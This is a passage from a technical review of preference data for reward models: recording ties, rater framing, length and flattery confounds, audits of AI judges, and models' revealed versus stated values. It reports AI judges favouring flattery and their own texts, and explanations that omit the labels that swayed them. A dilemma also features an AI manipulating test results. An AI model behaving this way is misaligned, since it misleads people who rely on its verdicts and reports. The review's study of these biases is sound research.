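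A low reward gap in this sense is the same as a high loss. Apart from an adjustment for answer length, Qi and colleagues kept the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues threw away. Their results may conflict because they used different models to rank the pairs. The pairs that a strong model gets wrong may reflect subtle but real preferences, while those that a model trained on half the data gets wrong may be pairs that a similar model can't learn from. The studies also used different datasets and kept different amounts of data, so the conflict remains unresolved.

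Qi and colleagues' result also gives little guidance on which pairs to show raters, because their measure depends on which answer the rater chose. Developers can calculate it only after paying for the choice. Before that, they can calculate only how uncertain the model is, which is what the adaptive surveys used.

None of these measures distinguishes between two kinds of close pair. Two answers that say nearly the same thing will have similar scores, and so will a complete answer and a cautious one whose strengths offset each other. Only the second pair can reveal an exchange rate between completeness and caution, by the earlier argument about identical trains. The harm Pang and colleagues found may come largely from pairs of near-copies, because training on them with DPO can make the model less likely to produce either answer. An experiment on near-equal packages would need pairs that are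 close in overall quality but very different in content.

### Recording ties

Developers could also let raters call a tie, but many discard close pairs instead. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's developers discarded pairs of similar answers when they trained Llama 3.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of using the ties. One comes from the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who assumed in 1967 that people pick an option only if its advantage passes a threshold, α. The chance of picking A is then

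P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(α − (r_A − r_B))),

the chance of picking B follows by swapping the two scores, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, so a rater facing two equal answers picks each a quarter of the time and calls a tie half the time. If A is two points ahead, she picks A 71% of the time, B 4% of the time, and calls a tie otherwise.

A forced pick always pushes the reward model's scores for two answers apart, while a recorded tie pulls them together. If a rater calls the complete and the cautious answers equal, the tie trains the model to value the extra completeness of one about as much as the extra caution of the other. A tie is much closer to a matching answer than a pick is, and it provides the kind of information that greatly reduced the number of questions needed in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

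For the translation experiments, Chen and colleagues had a model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They also identified about 14,000 tied pairs of summaries. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring answer labelled as the winner, made the models perform worse. Performance did not drop when they labelled the pairs as ties and used the formulas that allow for ties.

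This is good evidence that forcing a winner was part of the problem, but the ties came from automatic scores, not people. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a similar model and acknowledges the same shortage of human data. Like survey respondents, raters might call a tie to avoid a difficult comparison, and the reward model would then wrongly learn that the two answers are equal.

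### Changing how raters choose

A reward model can also go wrong because raters answer a different question from the one the developers had in mind. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught participants these values, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. Because the researchers knew the rewards, they could check how participants used them.

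Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One path goes three moves towards it and collects nothing, scoring −3. The other goes three moves the opposite way and collects two coins, scoring −1. The second path has the higher *partial return*, the points earned so far. But the first has the lower *regret*, the points lost compared with the best possible driving, because the first path can still finish with 40 points. The second can finish with at most 36, so its regret is four.

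The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one of these standards:

- They displayed each path's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. With about 40 people in each group, both displays shifted choices significantly towards the displayed standard.
- They trained people to calculate one of the standards and choose by it. With ten people in each group, this worked for both. When participants then moved to a different game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate.
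- They changed only the question. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret fitted the choices. Each group had nine people.

In a version of the game with random outcomes, none of the new questions significantly moved people towards the intended standard, and one moved them towards a different standard. The effects of wording were therefore small and hard to predict. The participants all knew the same point values, so the shifts came from how they applied those values.

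Getting raters to follow the assumed standard doesn't guarantee a better reward model either. People trained on partial return followed it closely, but when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues inferred rewards from their choices, those rewards led to worse driving than rewards inferred from untrained people's choices. The researchers say this is because partial returns don't contain enough information to identify the rewards. For example, adding a point to the reward for every move would not change which of two equally long paths had the higher total, but it could make it worthwhile to keep driving and never reach the goal.

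Raters comparing written answers can also judge them by different standards. A developer who asks "Which answer is safer?" will presumably see more picks of the cautious answer than one who asks "Which is more useful?" Neither set of picks would necessarily show how much completeness the raters would give up for caution if they were asking for themselves. This experiment used paths on a grid, so it can't show how large any such effect would be for text.

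### When a surface feature accompanies a value

Suppose the cautious answer is always the shorter one. Raters who consistently choose it may value caution, or they may just like short answers. If *w*_c is the weight they give to caution and *w*_s the weight they give to shortness, and the chosen answer leads by one unit on each, the difference in value is

w_c + w_s.

More choices of this kind can't separate the two weights. A total of 1.5 could come entirely from caution, entirely from shortness, or from any mixture of the two. If the cautious answer is later the longer one, the difference becomes w_c − w_s, and we can't tell from the earlier choices whether this is positive or negative.

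Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested how language models resolve this ambiguity. Each test has two stages:

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices. The user might always choose an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally.
2. The model predicts the user's choice between two new assistants, with the styles swapped. One avoids harm but writes informally, and the other is fair but writes formally.

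The model has followed the value if it predicts the harm-avoiding assistant, and the surface feature if it predicts the formal one. The values came from lists of moral duties and basic human values, and people had rated the surface features as shallow and fairly neutral. The tests covered eight areas, including healthcare, finance and law.

Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and each did so less than half the time. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, as the formula predicts, because extra examples with the same two features tied together add no information about which one matters. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in most comparisons. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

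The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the surface feature has not misread them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. The benchmark measures which explanation models favour when the examples fit both, and these models favoured the more visible one. It also gives models their examples in a prompt, so it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from thousands of ratings in which style and values are only partly linked. Newer models may behave differently.

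Someone designing pairs can fix this by holding the surface feature constant. If both answers have the same length and format, they differ in value only by w_c for each unit of caution and by whatever the other answer offers in return. When that is impossible, as when a more complete answer has to be longer, the designer can vary length separately across pairs, for example by including some wordy cautious answers.

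A rater's habit of picking the longer answer affects choices most when the two answers are nearly equal in quality, as the order of the options did in the South African price lists. A reward model trained on near-equal pairs would therefore learn much more about this habit than one trained on easy pairs. Controlling length and format doesn't remove every such habit, since raters may also break ties by picking the more cautious answer.

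### Scores and written reasons

Asking raters for scores avoids some of these problems. Equal scores record a tie automatically, and the difference between two scores shows roughly how much better one answer is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.39 in HelpSteer2, where raters gave scores, and 0.27 in MultiPref, where they compared answers. This is weak evidence for scores, because the two collections used different prompts and answers, and strong disagreements were more common in HelpSteer2.

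The three ratings of the reply to "Hello" show how unstable scores can be. Side-by-side comparisons may avoid any instability caused by changes in mood. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than judging an abstract quality. But their data consist of scores, which can't show whether the same people would have been more consistent when choosing between answers.

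Written reasons can reveal things that neither scores nor choices show. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so repeating the questions won't expose the difference, but asking them to explain a choice might. Reasons can also show whether a rater chose an answer because of a value or a surface feature such as length. A rater who writes "I chose this because it warns her about the interaction" gives information that 40 choices between short cautious answers and long complete ones would not.

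The *Deep Value Benchmark* offers some support for this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told language models which values were involved, the models matched values to options with high accuracy. They mainly struggled to infer the value from the choices. A stated reason can still be wrong. The people who chose between typists gave reasons only after choosing, and a rater who picked the longer answer out of habit may sincerely say she picked it for its accuracy. A developer can test such a reason with a new pair in which the shorter answer is the more accurate one.

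## AI judges comparing outputs of similar quality

Developers can rarely ask a human rater the same question twice, but they can ask an AI judge as often as they like. The judge has no memory of its earlier verdicts, so an auditor can show it two answers, swap their order or reword one of them, and see what changes the verdict. An audit of a single attribute usually goes like this:

1. Take a question and an answer to it.
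2. Write a second version that is just as correct but differs in one attribute, such as length, confidence, flattery, format or stated author.
3. Ask the judge which version is better, once in each order.
4. Do the same for many other questions, and count how often the version with more of the attribute wins.
5. Convert that share into a weight with the logit formula.

Suppose the longer version wins 70% of the comparisons. The judge's weight on the added length is then the log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. To convert this weight into quality grades, the auditor also needs pairs of equal length that differ by one grade on some quality scale. If the better answer wins about 65% of those, one grade has a weight of about 0.6, and the added length is worth 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4 grades.

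Showing the judge each pair in both orders separates the effect of length from the effect of position. If the longer answer wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 58% when it comes second, its average log-odds of winning are still 0.85. The weight on coming first is half the difference between the two log-odds, or about 0.53. Reward models usually score each answer separately, so an auditor can compare the two scores directly.

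The 70% means something slightly different for an AI judge than for a person. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) sent everyday questions twice to five language models released in 2026, and the models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. When a judge is this consistent, a 70% win rate mostly means that it prefers the longer answer on about 70% of questions. The 1.4 grades are therefore an average, and the judge may trade quality for length at quite different rates on different questions.

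The auditor also has to decide what counts as equal quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) averages the scores of two other AI judges and treats answers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. The judge under audit, or people, may not consider these answers equal. If the scorers favor long answers, a long answer that gets the same score as a shorter one is probably worse in some other way. A judge that favors length just as much will also rate the two equally, so the audit won't detect the bias.

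### Separating tie-breaks from trade-offs

A judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time may be giving length a constant weight of 0.85, or it may consider length only when it finds two answers equally good. To tell which, the auditor has to make the longer answer worse. The table shows how often the longer answer should win if each grade is worth 0.6.

| The longer answer is | Constant weight on length | Length used only to break ties |
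|---|---|---|
| equally good | 70% | 70% |
| one grade worse | 56% | 35% |
| two grades worse | 41% | 23% |
| three grades worse | 28% | 14% |

The first judge will pick a worse answer because it is longer, while the second uses length only to break ties between equally good answers. Breaking ties this way is harmless if nobody minds which answer wins, except that it can distort a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts.

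To detect a judge's dislike of an attribute, the auditor has to add it to the better answer rather than the worse one. Lukassen and colleagues showed this by adding invented citations to answers judged by eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The typical model picked the better of two answers 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had a citation, and 41% when the better one did. An auditor who had added citations only to the worse answers would have thought they made the models more accurate. Avoiding these citations may still be sensible, since they were fake and some were implausible.

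### Which answer comes first

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so quality can't explain why a judge changes its verdict after a swap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, giving similar answers. All the judges showed a strong position bias when the answers differed a little, and most favoured the first answer, but they always called a tie when the answers were identical.

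In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 15 AI judges compare answers from about 40 models with answers from a fixed baseline, showing each pair in both orders. On one set of questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each kept the same verdict after 82% of swaps, and Claude 3 Haiku after 57%. Judges kept their verdicts more often when the two answers differed more in quality.

Part of that relationship follows from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They calculated a model's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counting each reversed verdict as half a win, and defined the gap as the win rate's distance from 50%. If a judge reverses 40% of its verdicts on a model's answers, the model's win rate can't exceed 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points, compared with a maximum of 50 when there are no reversals. Frequent reversals therefore make the gap look small even if the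 answers differ greatly in quality.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used human ratings to measure the gap between the two texts in each pair. Six small language models compared 200 school texts, which teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays with human grades. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after 66% of swaps in the order of the two texts when the pair was in the closest quarter, and after 96% when it was in the furthest. The other models showed the same pattern, so position matters more for near-equal pairs.

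The same judge's bias could change direction between tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it favoured whichever text came first 97% of the time on school texts but only 3% of the time on student essays. An auditor who learned the judge's tie-break rule from one task would usually have predicted the wrong choice on the other.

Brocai and Becker argue that these reversals do little harm to a ranking. If one text is ahead of another by Δ in the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by Δ, so a wrong verdict on a near-tie is only weak evidence against the judge. In their simulation, all judges agreed with people on 60% of pairs, but a judge's ranking got much worse as more of its errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality. One real model, Gemma-3-4B, kept its verdict after only 22% of swaps on the school texts. Its ranking still had a correlation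 of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict after 78% of swaps.

This is a good reason not to reject a judge for being inconsistent on close pairs, at least when the aim is to rank texts that vary widely in quality. It applies less well to a judge that breaks ties by length. Showing both orders cancels a preference for the first answer, but this judge will pick the longer answer in both orders. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as people use judges to compare models that perform about equally well.

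In an experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the order of the two answers affected judges from 2026 much less than judges from 2024. They measured how often a verdict changed when the answers were swapped, minus how often it changed when the same prompt was sent again. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for the two 2024 judges, and at most 6 for the five 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All eight typed decision models still had a clear position bias, of up to 24 points, even though they were instructed to ignore the order. Each pair had a designated better answer, so the 2026 judges might do worse on closer pairs.

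### Length, tone and flattery

The attributes of an answer are harder to isolate than its position, because lengthening an answer can also make it clearer or vaguer. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of one attribute, then rewrite the result to take it out again. The judges compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have been similar in both.

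"Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness on four reward models and three language-model judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. The models favoured the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%, which correspond to log-odds weights of about 2.1 and 0.4.

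A large weight is not necessarily a mistake. The reward models, for example, preferred lists about as much as people did. But the judges chose the version that agreed effusively with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models differed from people most on jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because if a model and a group of people both chose at random, they would disagree on half the pairs even though neither was biased. The difference between how often models and people chose a given version is better evidence that they weigh the attribute differently.

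Some of the preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of the human choices used to train the reward models, when only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer contained extra jargon, flattery or a similar feature, and trained the reward models again. The average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But disagreement about flattery rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the extra training lowered that rate further.

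Most of these pairs were meant to be equal apart from one attribute, so they can't show how much quality a judge would give up for flattery. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used pairs with a known better answer and reports a susceptibility to flattery of only 8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the three judges that strongly favored flattery in the matched pairs. A judge that used flattery only to choose between answers of similar quality would produce both results. So would a judge that gave flattery a constant weight of 1.4, the log-odds of an 80% win rate, if the better answers in the 2026 test were usually ahead by more than that. The two tests also used different questions and rewrites.

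AI judges' preferences about answer length have changed. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers written by GPT-4-Turbo from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judges' biases. Both answers in a pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer. They padded one of the two and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padding. All five of the 2026 judges penalized it, often by enough to reject the clearer answer once it was padded. Choosing a judge therefore partly means choosing a length preference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found length bias in all but one, Skywork.

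Emotional tone had the strongest effect on the typed decision models. When the clearer answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language-model judges. This appears to be a trade-off rather than a tie-break, since the decision models had nearly always preferred the clearer answer before the rewrite.

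Typed decision models return a probability with each verdict. In most of the tests, the added attribute reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with less than 60% probability, and only 3% of those it had given with more than 90%. The logit formula predicts much the same pattern for an attribute with a constant weight, so the pattern does not by itself show that the attribute acts as a tie-breaker. An attribute worth 0.85 in log-odds can overturn a lead of 0.4 (60% probability) but not a lead of 2.2 (90%).

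Shifts in probability that leave the verdict unchanged are stronger evidence of a trade-off, because a rule that only broke exact ties would not produce them. In the tests of tone, citations, order and claimed majority opinion, the typical model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Tone and citations on the better answer also reversed verdicts the models had been confident about, so for those two attributes the evidence favours a trade-off over tie-breaking.

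The trade-off may not be a mistake, however. Some emotional rewrites reversed almost every language-model judge's verdict and others reversed almost none, so some rewrites may have made the answer worse. For example, a tearful explanation of a mathematics problem may be harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgements of the same rewrites could settle this, and they did not collect any.

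### A judge's own answers

A judge that prefers its own answers may be biased or may write better answers, and raw scores can't separate the two explanations. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' scores for their own answers with other judges' scores for the same answers, and found differences ranging from −38% to +90%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average of 5.78 and other models' texts 4.92, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower than the rest. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under control, but that labeling a text as the judge's own or another's did create a bias.

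Hard questions also make self-preference difficult to measure. A judge that gets a question wrong is likely to think its answer is right, and may prefer any similar answer for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own inferior answer with how often it favours an equally inferior one from a model of similar ability. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only the difference of five percentage points counts as self-preference.

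*UDA* reports that larger and more capable models often show stronger self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used reference judgements to control for answer quality, and found less self-preference in larger models. This control may explain the disagreement, because larger models tend to write better answers and so would seem to favour themselves more than they do if quality were ignored.

Judges also respond to how a text's author is labelled. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), they favoured texts labelled "expert", followed by "human", "LLM" and "unknown". On creative writing, swapping the human and LLM labels between two texts shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and those of a Gemini model by 22%. So if judges generally like AI-written text, it can't be because they know an AI wrote it. These experiments changed only the labels, so they don't show whether judges favour the style of AI writing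 when nobody tells them its source.

### Asking the judge what matters

An auditor can directly ask a judge which of two answers has more of an attribute, and how much that attribute matters. Judges agree fairly well on the first question. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on each of 87 attributes. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a steady answer found the other more insightful. Choosing between a more specific plan and a more insightful one is very close to the applicant's choice between pay and leave.

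Across the collection, two judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons even when they preferred different answers. This figure somewhat overstates agreement, because Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which excludes many close calls. Agreement was lower on some very important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

Cao and colleagues then fitted a logit formula to each judge's overall choices to find its weight on each attribute. Each judge's weights were similar when fitted on separate halves of the data, but weights differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. Most of these pairs differed on more than one attribute, so the weight on "specific" may partly reflect features that tend to accompany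 it, such as length.

Telling a judge which criteria to use does not determine how much each one counts. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), judges rated answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. The style ratings correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while conciseness hardly counted. Cao and colleagues gave judges the six criteria that best predicted a set of reference choices. This brought the verdicts of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, closer to the reference choices but moved its fitted weights further from the target. The 2026 judges that marked down padding had also been told to ignore length.

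Judges' explanations are a poor guide to what influenced them. In *The Silent Judge*, the judges never mentioned the author labels that shifted their verdicts, and instead wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found much the same, though a few models sometimes mentioned a date label.

Asking for numerical weights might work better. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using particular weights, then asked them to report the weights they used. The reported weights correlated with weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models evidently had some access to their own priorities, but an auditor who relied on the reported weights would get many exchange rates badly wrong. The models were also choosing between options in made-up scenarios, not judging other models' answers.

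*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) asks a model which criterion in each pair is more important, and allows it to answer that neither is. The method converts every "more important" answer to the same fixed ratio, then calculates weights from all the comparisons. Suppose a model ranks correctness first, completeness second and brevity third. Correctness gets 49% of the total weight if the ratio is 2, and 64% if it is 4. The exchange rates between criteria therefore depend largely on the ratio the designer chooses, because the model supplies only the order of priority.

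No published study seems to have asked an AI judge for its weights and then tested them against the judge's own verdicts on near-equal answers. An auditor could do this cheaply. The auditor would tell the judge how much the answers vary in length, correctness and so on, since importance weights mean little without a range, and ask it to divide 100 points among those differences. The auditor would then check how well the points predict the judge's verdicts on new pairs, with the 82% achieved by fitted weights as a rough target. Matched pairs would test individual weights more strictly. For example, a judge that gives length no points should pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers only about half the time.

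## Language models' choices compared with the values they state

An auditor can also have a language model choose between outcomes in the world or courses of action in a dilemma, instead of between answers it is grading. Its choices don't always match the values it states. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from different countries. It always answered "no preference" when that option was available, but it favoured some countries over others when it had to choose.

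### Forced choices between states of the world

Khan and colleagues were responding to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth.

1. Show the model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer.
2. Repeat the question, usually ten times, and also swap the order of the outcomes. Combine the answers into a probability that the model prefers each outcome.
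3. Fit a utility to every outcome.
4. Pick new pairs, mostly those whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, and fit the utilities again.

The fitting uses a close relative of the logit formula. Each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

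where Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. Two outcomes with the same mean give 50%. Step 4 is a form of utility balance, so many of the questions are near-ties on the current estimates.

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that contain a quantity, such as a number of lives saved in one country. For each good X they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X,

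and looked for quantities of two goods with the same utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's population if someone asks it outright.

They estimated the models' patience more directly, by offering a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum one to 60 months later, and finding the sum at which the model switched. Like the milkshake experiment, this method looks for the point where the two options are valued equally. GPT-4o's switching points closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which each further month of delay matters less than the one before. Humans tend to discount the future in the same way.

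Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also ranked outcomes similarly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, and when the question followed pages of unrelated programming work.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities don't just describe a habit of filling in "A" or "B". But the fire was imaginary, so the result shows only that models' answers to open questions tend to match their "A" or "B" choices, not that they would act on those answers.

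### What a forced pick between equals can show

The main objection to this method is that a model with no preference still has to pick something, and its pick may mean nothing outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues reply that their method already allows for this. A model that picks at random, or always picks "A", chooses each outcome 50% of the time once they average over both orders of the options, so the outcomes get equal fitted utilities.

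When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever one was labelled "A". At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both orders. So GPT-4o was trading money against a car sensibly, and it used "A" to mean "equal" at sums somewhere in between. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices, across a wide range of models.

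This is a good answer to the objection that position bias makes the choices meaningless. But it doesn't prove that a model that always chooses A is indifferent, because a strong position bias can hide a preference. Suppose a model favours the money by 1 in log-odds and option A by 4. It chooses the money 99% of the time when the money is option A and 5% of the time when it is option B, an average of 52%. Without the position bias, it would choose the money 73% of the time.

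A researcher who can see the model's internal scores can avoid this problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model limited to a single token (a word or part of a word) picks its answer by exactly the logit formula, applied to its scores for the possible answers. In the example, the log-odds of taking the money are 5 in one order and −3 in the other, and their average is the true lean of 1. The scores still don't measure value alone, since a habit of answering "A" raises the score for "A". The paper therefore treats coherence about economic content and indifference to irrelevant features as separate properties of a model.

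Averaging over both orders of the options can't remove the effect of a tie-break rule based on their content. A model that settles ties between patients in favour of the one from the poorer country will do so in both orders, and in the fitted utilities this will look like a real preference for people from that country.

The size of an exchange rate can help show whether a preference does more than break ties. If GPT-4o favoured Japanese lives only in exact ties, it would still save 20 Americans rather than 10 Japanese, and the estimated rate would stay close to one, as long as the test included such pairs. A rate of ten could instead come from a strong preference for Japanese lives, or from a weak preference in a model whose choices depend little on how many lives are at stake.

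Both produce the same figure because the exchange rate depends on a ratio. If the slope *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a),

which is ten when the gap between the two *b*s is 2.3 times *a*. Suppose *a* equals one unit of noise, the square root in the formula for P. The model then prefers ten Japanese to ten Americans 99% of the time. If *a* is only a tenth of a unit, it does so 59% of the time, and it prefers saving 20 Americans to saving ten only 53% of the time. Anyone quoting the exchange rate should therefore also report how often the model prefers more lives to fewer.

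*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a set of outcomes suited to comparing a model's choices with the values it states. It arranges outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into ladders of seven steps, each clearly better or worse than the last. An AI judge compares every pair of steps in both orders, which makes 42 comparisons per ladder, and ladders on which it gets fewer than 95% right are discarded. If a model preferred the worse of two steps on a remaining ladder, that would be a mistake, and a tie-break rule couldn't justify it because the steps are not equal in value.

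### Adding a neutral option

Khan and colleagues tested whether the lack of a neutral option explained the country preferences. They used the same 11 countries, showed every pair in both orders, and averaged three trials. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o's answers produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score. They conclude that the model largely constructs its answers in response to the format, and warn against calling the hierarchy a deep bias.

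The result resembles the one for people who valued women and men equally when matching but then mostly chose to save the women. "No preference" may be GPT-4o's considered answer, or it may be the answer that its training made most acceptable. In the latter case, GPT-4o could still favour some countries in a task that doesn't mention equality. The experiment also reported scores by country, not exchange rates, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o would choose if one group were much larger.

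The small-improvement test could help show whether GPT-4o answers "no preference" because it values the groups equally or because it is refusing to compare them. If it values them equally, it should stop giving that answer when one option saves 100 people and the other saves ten. If it still answers "no preference", it is refusing to compare, and the answer doesn't support a one-to-one exchange rate.

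An even better test would have a known answer. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) sets one up by telling a model what a certain user prefers and then asking it about that user. For instance, the user prefers a stable option to a variable one at equal expected value, and is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. The model sees the same options in three formats, which ask it to report the stated preference, pick one option, or choose from a menu that includes indifference. Since the researchers wrote the preferences, they know which picks are only tie-breaks. However, the design tests how well a model represents someone else's indifference, and the model's own choices could work differently.

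Khan and colleagues found that smaller changes in format matter too. They put 180 opinion questions to five models and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than a standard deviation of the differences between people in 15 countries. In a separate task with job applicants' cover letters, several of the models' apparent cultural preferences changed when they were asked to give reasons before a rating.

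This result and the stable rankings in *Utility Engineering* measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. When outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, two rankings can correlate very highly even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places. A high correlation over such a wide range is therefore weak evidence that choices between near-equal outcomes are stable.

### General principles and particular dilemmas

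*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares models' choices in specific scenarios with their answers to general questions. It uses 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and reciprocity, with several scenarios for each. The researchers asked each general question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model endorses a principle, then counted how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. A model that endorses a principle every time and follows it in 63% of scenarios has a deviation of 0.37. GPT-4.1's average deviation was also 0.37, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 0.36.

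Some of these deviations are not contradictions. One general question is whether people prioritise attractiveness over financial success in a partner. The model then plays someone choosing between a very attractive partner who earns $70,000 and an average-looking one who earns $90,000. A model could answer that most people prioritise looks and still choose the higher earner without contradicting itself. Another question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting either one or two other people, depending on the scenario. A model that accepts one death but not two has a limit on how many deaths it will cause to save five people, which is consistent with its general answer because that question covered only one death.

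Gu and colleagues also warn against asking both kinds of question in the same chat, because a model's answers are often made to fit what it has just said. An auditor who did so would be measuring the model's consistency within a conversation. People may similarly repeat a choice because they remember making it.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ran a larger comparison with a tool called LitmusValues. They drew up 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They got the model's stated ranking by asking it questions such as "Which is more important to uphold?" about every pair of values, and its revealed ranking by having it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system finds that another AI has been manipulating test results, but exposing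 the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values behind each action. When the model under test picks an action, the values behind it count as beating the values behind the other action. Chiu and colleagues turned these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and ranked the 16 values by rating.

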